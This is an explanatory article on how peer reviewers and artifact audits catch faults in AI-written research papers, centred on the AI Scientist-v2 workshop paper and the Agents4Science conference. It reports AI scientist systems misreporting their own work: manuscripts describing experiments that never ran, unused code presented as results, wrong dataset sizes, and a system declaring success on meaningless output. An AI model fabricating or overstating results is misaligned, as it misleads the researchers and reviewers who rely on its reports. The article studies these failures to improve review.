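# What peer reviewers catch and miss in AI-generated paper submissions

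## What a reviewer sees and what an audit sees

In peer review, a journal or conference asks other researchers in the field to read a paper, identify its faults and recommend whether to accept it. In machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data, the most prestigious venues are conferences rather than journals. Since 2025, their reviewers have also been reading papers by AI scientist systems, and a few of those papers have passed review. These systems use language models to take a research project from idea through experiments to a finished paper with little or no human help.

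Reviewers read the manuscript's text, tables, figures, references and appendix. An artifact audit checks the manuscript's claims against the research artifacts, which are the code, data, logs and raw result files. Reviewers often do not have these files or do not open them. An audit can therefore find faults that are not visible in the manuscript.

### From submission to decision

The field's three leading conferences are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Each has a main programme and a set of workshops on narrower themes. Workshops take early work, and NeurIPS says the ideas in workshop submissions may be only partly supported or still in progress.

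For its main conference, NeurIPS (2026) takes a single PDF with at most nine pages of main text, followed by references, optional appendices and a checklist on matters such as reproducibility and ethics. Code and data go into a separate ZIP file. The conference encourages authors to submit code but does not require it, and it tells reviewers that reading the supplementary material is optional. The handbook advises anyone who runs the code to set up an isolated environment first, because nobody has vetted the files for security. ICLR 2027 also asks for code without requiring it, and reviewers can skip both the code and the appendix.

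The review form has boxes for free text and a few scores. *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Khuong, Guyon and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides for a NeurIPS session, reproduces a typical one. Soundness, presentation and contribution are graded in words from "fair" to "excellent", followed by an overall rating and the reviewer's confidence. The 2026 forms at ICML and NeurIPS replace contribution with significance and originality, and NeurIPS calls soundness "quality" and presentation "clarity". Overall scales also differ between venues. A 6 is the top mark at ICML in 2026, but it meant only "weak accept" at the 2025 workshop that reviewed the best-known AI-written paper.

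The soundness score bears most directly on faulty experiments. For this score, ICML asks whether the evidence supports the claims, whether the methods suit the purpose and whether the experiments are well designed. It advises reviewers to check that the experiments test the hypotheses and that the empirical claims follow from the results. A reviewer can do all of this while taking the reported results as given. ICLR went further in its 2026 guide by telling reviewers to determine whether results are correct, but it also said they did not have to read the supplementary material. A reviewer probably could not confirm a measured number from the PDF alone.

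The confidence score at ICML and NeurIPS, which runs from 1 to 5, also indicates whether a reviewer checked the details. A 3 is defined as "fairly confident", with the mathematics and other details not carefully checked. Only a 5 is defined as including a careful check of them.

Reviewers recommend whether to accept a paper but don't make the decision. At a main conference, an area chair, a senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers, leads the reviewers' discussion and writes the meta-review, a final judgement that weighs the individual reviews. At NeurIPS, the area chair then makes the decision with a more senior colleague, and must write a justification as thorough as a full review to overrule unanimous reviewers. Authors can respond to the reviews before the decision. ICLR allows them to revise the paper, but NeurIPS allows only a text reply, which may link to code if a reviewer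 has asked for it. Workshop organisers recruit their own reviewers and make the decisions themselves, often without any exchange with the authors.

Workshops also accept a larger share of submissions than main conferences do. Sakana AI, in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), puts typical acceptance rates at 20 to 30% for the main conferences and 60 to 70% for workshops of the kind it submitted to. NeurIPS 2025 was within the conference range, accepting 5,290 of 21,575 papers (24.5%), and ICLR 2025 was slightly above it, at 32%.

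### What an AI scientist system leaves behind

The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university researchers, is the best-documented system of this type. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. The software proposes ideas, searches the literature to drop those too close to existing work, writes and runs the experiments, plots the results and fills in a conference template section by section. In its more open-ended mode, it organizes the experiments as a tree. It tries many variants of a script, marks those that crash or produce misleading plots as buggy, and builds on the most promising of the rest. For every attempt it stores the script, the plan behind it, the plotting script, any error message, the running time, the performance figures and a critique of the code. The system saves training and test measurements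 in separate data files and keeps notes in the style of a laboratory journal, from which it later writes the paper. The manuscript therefore presents a selection from a much larger record that includes the failed attempts.

### Five kinds of fault

For comparing reviewers with auditors, it is more useful to group a paper's faults by what a person would need in order to see them than by subject, such as statistics, citations or novelty, as is usually done.

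| Kind of fault | What one needs to see it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal contradiction | The manuscript | The abstract gives an accuracy of 91%, the results table 87%. |
| Design fault | The manuscript and expert judgement | The authors test a method for long-range memory on five-word sentences. |
| Conflict with the outside record | The literature, or another public source | The reference list includes a 2021 article that no journal published. |
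| Conflict with the artifacts | Code, data or logs | The text reports an average over five runs, and the log contains one. |
| Omission | A sense of what ought to be there, and sometimes the artifacts | The paper never compares its new method with the simple one it should replace. |

Any reviewer with the time and expertise can find internal contradictions and design faults. To find a conflict with the outside record, somebody also has to look up the reference or the earlier result, which is tedious when the reference list is long.

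A reviewer cannot establish that a paper conflicts with its artifacts by reading the paper alone, however carefully. A fabricated result, meaning a number or experiment that no run produced, can agree completely with the abstract, the figures and the conclusion. An alert reviewer may suspect that such a result is too good to be true, and that suspicion is worth recording in the review, but confirming it requires checking the files.

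Reviewers can catch only some omissions. Most machine-learning reviewers expect an ablation study, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a method to see what that part contributes, and will notice if it is missing. But if the authors dropped a dataset on which the method failed without saying so, only someone who compares the paper with the logs will notice.

Some faults could go in more than one row. One example is train-test overlap, where test examples also occur in the training data, so a model can score well by memorizing them. If the manuscript describes how the authors generated their data, an expert may be able to infer the overlap from that description. Otherwise, somebody has to open the data files. It makes sense to place each fault according to the least evidence that would have exposed it in that paper.

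An audit can also miss problems. If the code runs a pointless experiment and the manuscript describes it accurately, an auditor who only compares the two will find no conflict. The argument for audits therefore supports adding them to expert review. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies peer review, has proposed that journals and conferences inspect the logs and generated code of AI-written research. In the slides that Khuong and colleagues assembled, Shah asks venues to require AI scientist systems to submit those files and suggests that language models check them.

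### Detection rate and false positives

Suppose a paper has ten known faults and a reviewer reports seven problems. Four match known faults, so the detection rate, the share of known faults that a reviewer names, is 40%. The other three are false positives, complaints about faults that are not there. A second reviewer reports 25 problems, of which eight match known faults and 17 are false positives. The detection rate doubles to 80%, but an area chair who works through the second review will find that about two in three complaints are wrong, so both figures are needed to judge a review.

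Both also depend on how the faults became known. Researchers who plant errors in a paper know exactly how many they planted. After an audit, the only known faults are the ones the auditors found, so a complaint that matches none of them could be a false positive, or it could point to a real fault that the auditors missed.

An acceptance is weak evidence about either number. A reviewer may name a serious fault and still vote to accept because the idea deserves discussion, or miss every fault and vote to reject because the idea is old. The acceptance rate also matters. If a workshop receives 100 papers, 40 of them seriously flawed, and accepts 70, at least ten flawed papers get in even if the reviewers recognise all 40, because only 60 papers are sound.

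A main conference could in principle be strict enough to avoid this, but its decisions are not very consistent. In 2021 NeurIPS had two independent committees judge the same submissions. One rejected 52% of the papers the other had accepted, according to the figures Lu and colleagues use as their human benchmark. The experiment measured disagreement about merit rather than skill at finding faults, but it is still a reason not to treat a single acceptance as proof that a paper's experiments are sound.

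### Machine-written papers that have passed

Three systems are known for getting papers through review in 2025, each with a different amount of human help. The AI Scientist-v2 paper was the least edited. It was the only one of three submitted manuscripts to score above the acceptance threshold at an ICLR workshop. Sakana AI's team supplied a broad topic, filtered the outputs at each stage and chose the three manuscripts, but did not change the text.

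Carl is an AI system from the startup Autoscience Institute. ICLR 2025 workshops accepted three of its four submissions, which involved what Undark calls "varying levels of human input", and the reviewers did not know that an AI system had written them. Sakana AI, a competitor, describes what are evidently the same papers without naming Carl. It says that people wrote the related-work section, polished the language and edited citations and formatting by hand. It also says that the papers went to the Tiny Papers track, which has lower requirements, and that the reviewers on average recommended rejection. Buntz (2025) reports in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically peer-reviewed paper* that Autoscience compares itself favorably with Sakana, citing its higher success rate, its passage through meta-review and its choice of standard workshops over one devoted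 to negative results.

Both descriptions of the venue may be fair. According to the AI for Peace workshop, ICLR dropped its separate Tiny Papers track in 2025 and now has each workshop take short papers "with an eye towards inclusion". If the scores were as low as Sakana AI reports, the reviewers may have seen many problems in Carl's first accepted papers, and the organisers let the papers in anyway. Acceptance therefore doesn't show that reviewers missed a paper's problems. Carl later had a full-length paper accepted at an ICLR 2025 workshop, and Autoscience says people edited only its citations and formatting.

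Zochi, a system from the company Intology, passed the most selective review. Its paper on getting language models to abandon their safety rules over several turns of conversation entered the main proceedings of the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the leading conference on language processing. ACL (2025) counted more than 8,300 submissions and accepted 1,700 for the main conference, about one in five. Intology's *zochi publishes a paper* says that the system passed review independently, and that its meta-review score of 4 put the paper in the top 8.2% of submissions. According to the same announcement, people chose the general research area, made the figures, formatted citations, fixed minor errors, verified all results and code before submission, and wrote the replies to the reviewers. "Independently" therefore seems too strong, since the checking gave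 Intology's staff a chance to remove conflicts between paper and code before any reviewer saw them, and replies to reviewers can decide a borderline case.

The AI Scientist-v2 paper is the only one whose reviewer scores and audit both appear to be public. Sakana AI's team, which built the system, did the audit itself, reviewing the code and releasing its own critical reviews of all three manuscripts. Reviews of two of Carl's papers are public, but no artifact audit of them seems to be. Intology reports Zochi's meta-review score and says it ran an internal check, but doesn't report what the check found. Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions*, the public list of submissions to a 2025 conference for AI-written research, can include both for a larger set of papers, with scores from three AI reviewers (language models that write reviews) and, where available, an automated audit of the code.

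## The AI Scientist-v2 paper at an ICLR 2025 workshop

The AI Scientist-v2 writes its experiment code from scratch instead of adapting a script that people supply. The workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which covers deep learning ideas that looked promising but did not work, reviewed its three manuscripts. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the system's developers released two of its three workshop reviews, extracts from the code, and their own assessment. An outside researcher then published a much harsher assessment.

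### The experiment

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment with the consent of ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers, and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved it. Their three manuscripts were among 43 submissions. Reviewers could opt out of reviewing AI-generated papers. They knew in advance that some papers might come from an AI system, but not which ones. This gave them some reason to be suspicious, but the chance that any particular paper was AI-written was only about 7%.

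Reviewers gave one manuscript scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, an average of 6.33. A 6 meant a weak accept, and a 7 meant "good paper, accept". The manuscript ranked around 19th of 43 submissions, in the top 45%, at a workshop that accepted about 70%.

The paper passed the scoring stage but never faced a final decision. The developers had agreed with the organisers beforehand to withdraw any manuscript that got through, because researchers had not yet settled whether AI-written papers belong in the same venues as human ones. The organisers knew the paper would be withdrawn and did not carry out a meta-review. Sakana AI acknowledges that the organisers could in theory still have rejected it. According to Lu and colleagues, the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

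### How people chose the manuscripts

The developers chose among the system's ideas and then among its finished manuscripts, but they did not edit the code or the figures. They first gave the system the workshop's theme, and it produced about twenty ideas. They then changed the prompt to ask for applications in fields such as finance, agriculture and public health, and it produced about twenty more. They picked two ideas from the first batch and one from the second.

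The system ran the whole process several times for each idea. Each run used a different random seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices, and so produced a different manuscript. Yamada and colleagues read the manuscripts and submitted the best one for each idea, which they compare to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to send out. They wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passes review, not how often it does so. The scores are therefore weak evidence of the quality of a typical run.

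The 2026 article in *Nature* lists three selection criteria: the idea suited the workshop, the formatting was correct, and the code correctly implemented the idea and ran without errors. If the developers applied the last criterion as Lu and colleagues describe it, someone had looked at the code before any reviewer saw the paper. Either that check missed the faults in the code, or the developers noticed them and submitted the paper anyway.

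### The method and its negative result

*Compositional Regularization* (2025) is about compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a child who knows the digits and understands addition can work out 3+8 without having seen that sum before. Neural networks often fail at this, and the AI system proposed a change to their training that might help.

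The network is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one symbol at a time. It converts each symbol into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for that symbol wherever it occurs. It then uses the embedding to update its hidden state, another list of numbers that serves as a memory of what it has read so far. After the last symbol, a final layer turns the hidden state into an answer.

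Training adjusts the network so as to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For arithmetic, the obvious loss is the average squared difference between the network's answers and the correct ones. The manuscript adds a penalty to it:

L_comp = 1/(T − 1) × Σ ‖hₜ₊₁ − hₜ‖², summed from t = 1 to t = T − 1

Here T is the number of symbols and hₜ is the hidden state after symbol t. To compute each term in the sum, one subtracts one state from the next, entry by entry, squares the differences and adds them up. For the expression "3+4", the penalty is the average of two such terms, one for the step from "3" to "+" and one for the step from "+" to "4". The total loss is L_main + λL_comp, where L_main is the ordinary loss and λ sets the penalty's weight. Abrupt changes in the hidden state increase the penalty. The manuscript's rationale is that gradual changes encourage the network to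 build up its answer additively, which would be a simple form of compositionality.

The system trained the network on 1,000 randomly generated expressions such as "3+4" and "7*2", and tested it on 200 expressions described as "not seen during training". Without the penalty, the network reached about 84% accuracy. Raising λ made the hidden states change less, according to the manuscript, but accuracy did not improve and sometimes fell. Greater "operator complexity" made the task harder with or without the penalty. The manuscript's conclusion is that the penalty does not improve generalization and may interfere with learning the task. The workshop had asked for negative results like these.

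The system's original plan included SCAN and COGS, two established tests of compositional generalization, as well as machine translation and comparisons with rival methods. None of these experiments is in the manuscript.

### What the workshop reviewers wrote

Two of the three reviewers allowed the developers to publish their reviews. The one who gave the 7 reported a confidence of 4 out of 5, liked the idea of "squeezing" the hidden state, and praised the baseline and the ablations. This reviewer wanted more intuition about why the penalty should encourage compositionality, and suggested an experiment or a visualisation. The reviewer also objected that the paper tests only one architecture, and asked how transformers, the type of network behind current language models, would do. The reviewer added that the paper does not clearly connect the penalty with operator complexity.

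The other published review, one of the three votes to accept, is two short paragraphs long and gives the paper a score of 6. The reviewer called the paper "a great example of challenges that occur during such approaches" and asked only for experiments on other tasks. They reported a confidence of 2, which on the workshop's form means "it is quite likely that the reviewer did not understand central parts" of the paper.

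The third review is available only through Yamada and colleagues' summary of all three. They write that all reviewers asked for a clearer justification of the penalty, but the confidence-2 review contains no such request, so the summary makes the reviewers look more critical than they were.

The complaint about a single architecture is mistaken if taken literally, because the appendix also includes experiments with two other networks. One is an LSTM with attention, a mechanism that lets the network weigh all the symbols it has read when it forms its answer. The other is a simple recurrent neural network (RNN), an older and plainer design. The reviewer probably did not read the appendix closely, if at all. The underlying point still holds, because neither network is a transformer and the appendix does not report how the penalty changes the accuracy of either. The appendix was also worth reading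 because it contains the paper's plainest contradiction.

### What the developers found

According to the appendix, the network with attention was about as accurate as the one without, but the accompanying figure shows the network with attention at 100%, well above the baseline. A reader can catch the mistake by comparing the two. The caption repeats the mistake, and the text concludes from it that the network's difficulty does not come mainly from an inability to focus on the relevant symbols.

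The developers marked several similar mismatches in the main text and appendix. The text gives the baseline's accuracy as about 84%, but the curve it refers to stops at about 40%. The developers suspect that the plot cuts off the later part of training, since a second plot from a similar setup shows 84%. One caption describes falling accuracy where the graph shows rising loss. Another describes results for several rates of dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training), but the figure shows only the best configuration.

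They also found that the manuscript credits the LSTM to a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues instead of to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who introduced it in 1997. The textbook is real, so this is a misattribution rather than an invented reference. Sakana AI calls such citation errors embarrassing. The reference list also gives one work a co-author called "Mentor", perhaps because the system copied a line naming the mentor of a student project.

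The remaining faults show up only in the code. The most consequential for the method is that the code computes the penalty on the embeddings, not on the hidden states. A symbol's embedding is the same wherever the symbol occurs, so this version pulls the vectors for "3", "+" and "4" towards one another and does not directly constrain the network's running memory. At the extreme, all symbols would have the same vector and the network could not tell a 3 from a 7. Yamada and colleagues treat this mainly as unclear wording and recommend that the manuscript say "embeddings". That seems too mild, because the reviewer who liked the idea of constraining the hidden state was praising an experiment that the system had not run.

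The printed code also departs from the formula by averaging the squared differences over the 64 entries of each vector instead of adding them up, so any given λ has 1/64 of the effect a reader would expect. The list of settings includes penalty weights of 0.3 and 0.7, but the developers found that the system had tried 0.01 instead of those two. The list also names an activation function, a standard component of neural networks, that the code does not use. Reporting experiments that nobody ran meets the definition of fabricating results, although little in the paper depends on these experiments.

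### How much of the test set was new

The developers' most serious finding is that the test data overlapped with the training data. The function that generates the expressions picks two numbers from 1 to 9 and an operator at random. It produces the training and test sets in the same way, and nothing checks whether an expression is in both. The developers used it to generate ten datasets with addition and multiplication, and report that on average about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set.

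An overlap of that size could inflate a score. If the network had memorised the overlapping 57% of the test expressions and answered them all correctly, it would need another 27 percentage points from the remaining 43% to reach 84% overall. Its accuracy on new expressions would then be 27/43, or about 63%.

However, the two figures come from different data. The 84% comes from the original run, and the manuscript does not specify which operators that run used. The 57% comes from the developers' simulations. The setups are probably similar, because the baseline scored 85% when the developers re-ran the generated code with the numbers 1 to 9. The 57% also looks much too low, which is a bigger problem for the illustration.

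With nine choices for each of the two numbers and two choices of operator, only 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 expressions are possible. The chance that a given expression is missing from 1,000 random training draws is (161/162)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. On average, about 99.8% of the test items should therefore already be in the training data.

The developers' figure probably comes from counting each shared expression once, however many times it occurs in the test set, and dividing by 200. A random test set of 200 items contains about 115 different expressions on average, and nearly all of them are also in the training set. Dividing 115 by 200 gives about 57%. Using all four arithmetic operators would raise the number of possible expressions to 324, but the expected overlap would still be about 95%.

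If the main experiments used this function, the 63% estimate has no basis. On average, the test would have contained fewer than one new expression with two operators and about nine with four. The reported 84% would mostly measure how well the network had learned its training examples, of which it got roughly one in six wrong. The experiment could then neither support nor refute the manuscript's main finding, that discouraging changes in the hidden state does not help with unseen expressions. Hardly any of the test expressions would have been unseen, and the code applied the penalty to something other than changes in the hidden state.

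The developers also ran a harder version of the task to find out why the network with attention had scored 100%. When they replaced the numbers 1 to 9 with 10 to 19, its accuracy fell to 56%, and the baseline's fell from 85% to 0%. They concluded that the original task had been too easy for the network with attention. That is plausible, but the new version may not test generalization either. It allows only 200 expressions with two operators, so if the developers kept the same sample sizes, nearly all the test items were again in the training data. The baseline's 0% would then mean that it could not learn to predict the larger answers precisely enough, since the code counts an answer as correct only if it is within 0.5 of the true value.

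A reviewer could have suspected, without seeing the code, that the training and test sets overlapped. The manuscript describes expressions made of digits and operators and gives the size of the training set. Ten digits and four operators allow only 400 expressions of the form "3+4", so a training set of 1,000 random ones would leave few unseen expressions for testing. But the manuscript also mentions test expressions with greater operator complexity, which might have been new. Only the code or the data could show whether they were.

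### An outside researcher's objection

Idle Words' *The Promises and Pitfalls of AI Scientists*, a blog post by a researcher who signs the notes on the manuscript only as "liu", gives the paper 2 out of 10. The main objection is that a network can minimize the penalty in the paper's formula without composing anything. If the hidden state never changes, every difference in the sum is zero, so the penalty is also zero, its best possible value. But such a network ignores its input, whereas compositionality means that the output depends on the parts of the input.

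That alone would not rule out the idea, since other penalties in machine learning also have useless minima. Weight decay, one of the most common, would on its own push every parameter in a network to zero. Here the ordinary loss counteracts the penalty, because a network with a constant state would get most of the answers wrong.

The objection is strong because there is no good argument that smaller changes in memory lead to better composition. The blogger finds only a partial rationale, which is that the penalty would discourage sudden shifts away from literal meaning, like the one needed to understand the idiom "raining cats and dogs". But discouraging such shifts does not teach a network to combine parts. The blogger also points out in a note on the manuscript that arithmetic is a poor test for the idea, since reading 400 after "3+" should change the hidden state more than reading 4.

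The workshop reviewer who gave the 7 noticed the same gap but considered it less serious than the blogger did. The reviewer asked for more intuition and thought a revision could fill the gap, while the blogger took it as a sign that the idea made no sense.

Unlike the reviewers, the blogger knew that an AI system had written the paper and worked from a copy that included the developers' comments. But the formula is on the second page, and reading that far took about five minutes, according to an estimate on Idle Words.

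### What one needed to see each fault

The table compares the three readings. For the workshop, "no mention" covers the two published reviews and the developers' summary of all three.

| Fault | Workshop reviewers | Developers | Outside researcher | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No good reason why the penalty should help | Asked for more intuition | Named it | Main objection | Manuscript and expert judgement |
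| Only simple, artificial tasks | Asked for other tasks | Named it | Called the task unsuitable | Manuscript and expert judgement |
| Text on attention contradicts its figure | No mention | Named it | Complained of mismatched figures in general | Manuscript |
| Accuracy of 84% in the text, 40% in the plot | No mention | Named it | Complained of mismatched figures in general | Manuscript |
| LSTM credited to a textbook | No mention | Named it | Complained of odd citations in general | Literature |
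| Penalty on embeddings, not hidden states | No mention | Named it | Knew it from the developers' comments | Code |
| "Unseen" test items in the training data | No mention | Named it, but probably undercounted | No mention | Code or data |
| Settings that no run used | No mention | Named it | No mention | Code or logs |

The reviewers named two of the eight faults, both design weaknesses. They could not have confirmed the last three without the files. They could have caught the other three, two by comparing the text with the figures and one by checking a well-known reference. Lack of access to the code therefore explains only part of what they missed. The count is rough, because listing every faulty caption separately would lower the share they caught.

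### Was the paper technically sound?

Yamada and colleagues considered the paper technically sound but not good enough for the main conference. Their review rates soundness and contribution as "good" and presentation as "fair". It gives the paper 5 out of 10 as a workshop submission and 4 as a conference submission. On their scale a 5 is a borderline accept, so these scores are not directly comparable with the workshop's. The review does not list the train-test overlap as a weakness. The overlap is mentioned only in a separate code review, so the scores may not take it into account. Idle Words, by contrast, calls the paper "completely terrible".

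A weak idea need not disqualify a paper from a workshop on negative results, because if the idea is tested properly and fails, others can save themselves the effort. But the developers' own inspection showed that this test was not done properly, so "technically sound" is hard to defend. The outside researcher's verdict seems closer to the truth, although the researcher based it on the idea and the presentation and did not mention the overlap.

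The developers have since become more critical of the idea. In their 2025 review, they mentioned the unclear reasoning behind the penalty under "strengths", as a reservation about an otherwise interesting approach. In the supplement to the *Nature* article, Lu and colleagues call the lack of a convincing theoretical justification a primary weakness, though they still regard the paper as a borderline accept for a workshop. They also repeat the 57% figure and say that the overlap could affect the reliability of the results.

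The main article does not mention the overlap. Its list of common failures includes naive ideas, incorrect implementations, errors in experiments, inaccurate citations and duplicate figures, but nothing specific about test data. In its 2026 announcement of the article, Sakana AI lists similar limitations and says the paper scored higher than 55% of the human-authored papers, but does not mention the overlap either.

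### The two rejected papers

The workshop's reviewers were much harder on the other two manuscripts. One was about how label noise (wrong labels in the training data) affects calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. It received a 3, a clear rejection, in both published reviews. One reviewer could not see how the experiments supported the abstract's claim that label noise makes models overconfident, and asked for a more refined way of adding noise and more calibration measures. The other thought the paper was unfinished, pointing to unreadable figures and question marks in place of citations.

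The second reviewer also noticed a sign of a more important fault, without access to the code. The manuscript describes using temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a model's raw outputs by a constant to adjust its confidence, and the reviewer complained that its effect was unclear. When the developers read the code, they found that the system had written a temperature-scaling component but never used it. The manuscript's report that the technique slightly reduced the calibration error was therefore fabricated. The developers think the system probably mistook its own plans and unused code for completed experiments when it wrote the paper.

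Other numbers in this manuscript were wrong. The text gives an accuracy of about 85% where the figure shows 75%, and a calibration error of up to 0.35 where the figure shows about 0.24. It also reports 100 passes through the training data, but the code made only 20 or 30. A careful reader could have caught the first two errors but not the third, and the published reviews mention none of them.

The third manuscript, on recognising crop pests in photographs, scored 3, 7 and 4. The reviewer who gave the 3 objected that the paper drew conclusions about real farms without testing the model on one. The reviewer who gave the 4 questioned a robustness score devised for the paper, the ratio of accuracy on altered images to accuracy on normal ones, and warned that an unbalanced dataset could distort it.

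Only an audit revealed that the experiments had used about 2,500 images, not the 25,126 reported in the manuscript. The developers contributed to this error. The system could not download the dataset by itself, so they downloaded it and cut it to a tenth of its size to save time.

The manuscript also describes "multi-dataset training", which would normally mean training one model on several datasets. The system had written code to do this, but it did not run successfully. The version the system used instead trained a separate model on each dataset. The reviewer who gave the 3 could not tell what the term meant, particularly since the datasets had different numbers of classes. The reviewer who gave the 7 judged the paper significant, partly because it analysed how multi-dataset training affects performance.

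## Agents4Science 2025: AI reviewers, then human experts

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, put 253 manuscripts through review, compared with the three from Sakana AI's team. Its first reviewers were language models. The organisers, from Stanford University and Together AI, expected these reviewers to miss some errors. They told prospective authors that studying those errors would be instructive, and they made all the reviews public so that others could look for them.

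### From 315 submissions to 48 papers

Papers could come from any field of science, but an AI system had to be the first author and contribute substantially to planning, carrying out and writing up the work. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers handled the 315 submissions. They rejected 62 incomplete papers without review. Three AI reviewers, based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, then scored each of the other 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4.0 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. After weighing both kinds of review, the organisers accepted 48 papers, or 19% of the complete submissions. Authors could not reply to the reviews or revise their papers.

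Nearly two thirds of the complete submissions were about AI and machine learning. Some came from Jr. AI Scientist, a system whose developers also checked its papers, but most authors worked with general-purpose language models. Only about one in six accepted papers involved a specialised research agent. Authors had to declare how much people had contributed. They reported that AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of submissions, but in only 14.9% of accepted papers. Human help may have improved the papers, though authors can easily misjudge their own share of the work.

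People also decided what the reviewers saw. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes how one accepted paper was produced. The system behind it attempted four research ideas and completed one. Across these attempts, it reported success when its output was plainly meaningless, and it once went on to test a hypothesis although its baseline had performed 95% below established benchmarks. The people in charge also toned down overoptimistic claims while the system was writing the paper. The reviewers therefore saw the one project that had worked, without some of the exaggeration that might have made them suspicious.

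### How the organisers tuned the AI reviewers

All three AI reviewers had the same instructions, with the NeurIPS 2025 reviewing guidelines as a rubric. The organisers repeatedly revised the wording to increase the correlation between the models' scores and the average human score, using anonymised papers from ICLR 2022 and ICLR 2025 and the scores and decisions those papers had received.

Tuning an AI reviewer to match ICLR reviewers' scores rewards it for predicting how reviewers will receive a paper rather than for finding the paper's faults. Suppose the ICLR reviewers missed a train-test overlap and gave a paper high scores. An AI reviewer that noticed the overlap and gave a low score would reduce the correlation with their scores, which would give the organisers a reason to change its instructions. Tuning on papers with known errors would avoid this problem, but ICLR's records contain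 scores and decisions, not lists of confirmed errors.

Correlation also ignores how strict a reviewer is. If human reviewers give three papers a 3, a 4 and a 5, a model that gives them 1, 2 and 3 correlates perfectly with the humans, and so does a model that gives them 4, 5 and 6. With a threshold of 4, the strict model would reject all three papers and the lenient one would pass them all.

### Three reviewers with different standards

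The AI reviewers had very different standards. The averages and distances in this table come from Bianchi and colleagues. The ranges come from *Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?* (2026), an outside analysis of the public reviews. It identifies the AI reviewers only by number, but its averages match the organisers' figures.

| AI reviewer | Average score | Range of scores | Mean distance from the human score |
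|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 1 to 4 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1 to 5 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 1 to 6 | 2.73 |

The average correlation between two AI reviewers was 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. For 49% of papers, the outside analysis found a gap of at least three points between the highest and lowest AI scores. GPT-5 gave one paper a 1 and called it "fundamentally flawed", while Gemini gave it a 6 and praised its "outstanding quality". Yet all 751 AI reviews in the analysis reported a confidence of 5 out of 5, the level meant for reviewers who have checked the details carefully. The human experts' average confidence was 3.5.

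Gemini's scores had the most influence on which papers reached an expert. According to the outside analysis, the average of the three scores had a 90% correlation with Gemini's score alone. This is probably because Gemini's scores were more spread out. The analysis attributes it to Gemini's high marks, but adding two points to Gemini's score for every paper would leave the ranking unchanged. The high marks did matter for the fixed threshold of 4.0, because a paper with a 6 from Gemini needed only a 3 from each of the other two reviewers, which is below the middle of the scale.

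GPT-5's scores were the closest to the human experts', but that doesn't make it a good judge, because a program that gave every paper a 3 would also do well on this measure if most of the experts' scores were between 2 and 4. The experts' scores do seem to have been low, even though papers needed an average of 4.0 from the AI reviewers to reach them. Gemini could give at most a 6, so if it scored nearly every paper higher than the expert did, its mean distance of 2.73 implies that the experts' average was about 3.3 or less.

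The outside analysis reports that the average AI score for the shortlisted papers was about one point higher than the human score. Part of this gap is probably due to selection. The organisers shortlisted papers for their high AI scores, and some of those scores would have been high by luck, so a fresh assessment by anyone would tend to be lower. No expert read the other 174 papers, so the scores can't show whether the AI reviewers rejected good work or how many faults they missed in those papers.

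*Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?* suggests a different way to choose papers for human review. It recommends sending experts the 62 papers that Gemini scored at 5 or more and GPT-5 at 2 or less. Experts would then spend their time where the AI reviewers disagree most. This would not help with faults that all three AI reviewers miss, because such faults need not cause disagreement.

### Which faults the reviewers named

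In Bianchi and colleagues' examples, the mistakes that AI reviewers caught are mostly contradictions within the manuscript. All three AI reviewers noticed that the abstract of a biomedical paper did not match its content. One complained that the paper made conflicting claims about which of two genes, SV2A or GRIN2A, was the best prognostic biomarker, a measurable sign that helps predict the course of a disease. The same reviewer pointed out impossible numbers in the figure captions. In another paper, an AI reviewer found that R², the share of the variation in the data that a model explains, was 0.0148 in the text but 0.005 in a table. The published workshop reviews of the AI Scientist-v2 paper mention no contradictions like these, although the paper contained several.

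AI reviewers could also recognise a weak design. One objected that a study covered only two overlapping lines at off-peak times and used simplified models of demand. The human expert made nearly the same complaint about the study's scope. These are the organisers' chosen examples, so they don't show how often AI reviewers find such faults.

The organisers also give an example of a far too generous review, in which Gemini called a paper on generating human-like text "technically flawless, rigorously evaluated, and highly impactful". The human expert noticed that the paper did not show a complete analysis of its three datasets, and suspected that the authors had either not finished the experiments or selected the positive results. The expert also complained that the paper did not properly present the literature study behind its principles of human writing. Confirming the suspicion about the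 experiments would have required the logs, but the missing analysis was visible in the manuscript.

Submission 195 is the clearest case in the outside analysis of a fault that only a human named. The expert gave it a 2 because its benchmark, the test it used to compare methods, was flawed. The analysis reports an average AI score of 6.0 for this paper, which is impossible if GPT-5 never gave more than a 4, so the figure may be Gemini's score alone. The analysis also lists leaked test data, unfair comparisons and poor reproducibility among the faults that humans catch and AI reviewers miss, but gives no counts.

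There is less evidence about faults that an AI reviewer caught and a human expert missed. Bianchi and colleagues do not quote a human review of the biomarker paper or of the paper with two values for R². If all three AI reviewers found severe inconsistencies in a paper, it probably scored too low to reach a human expert.

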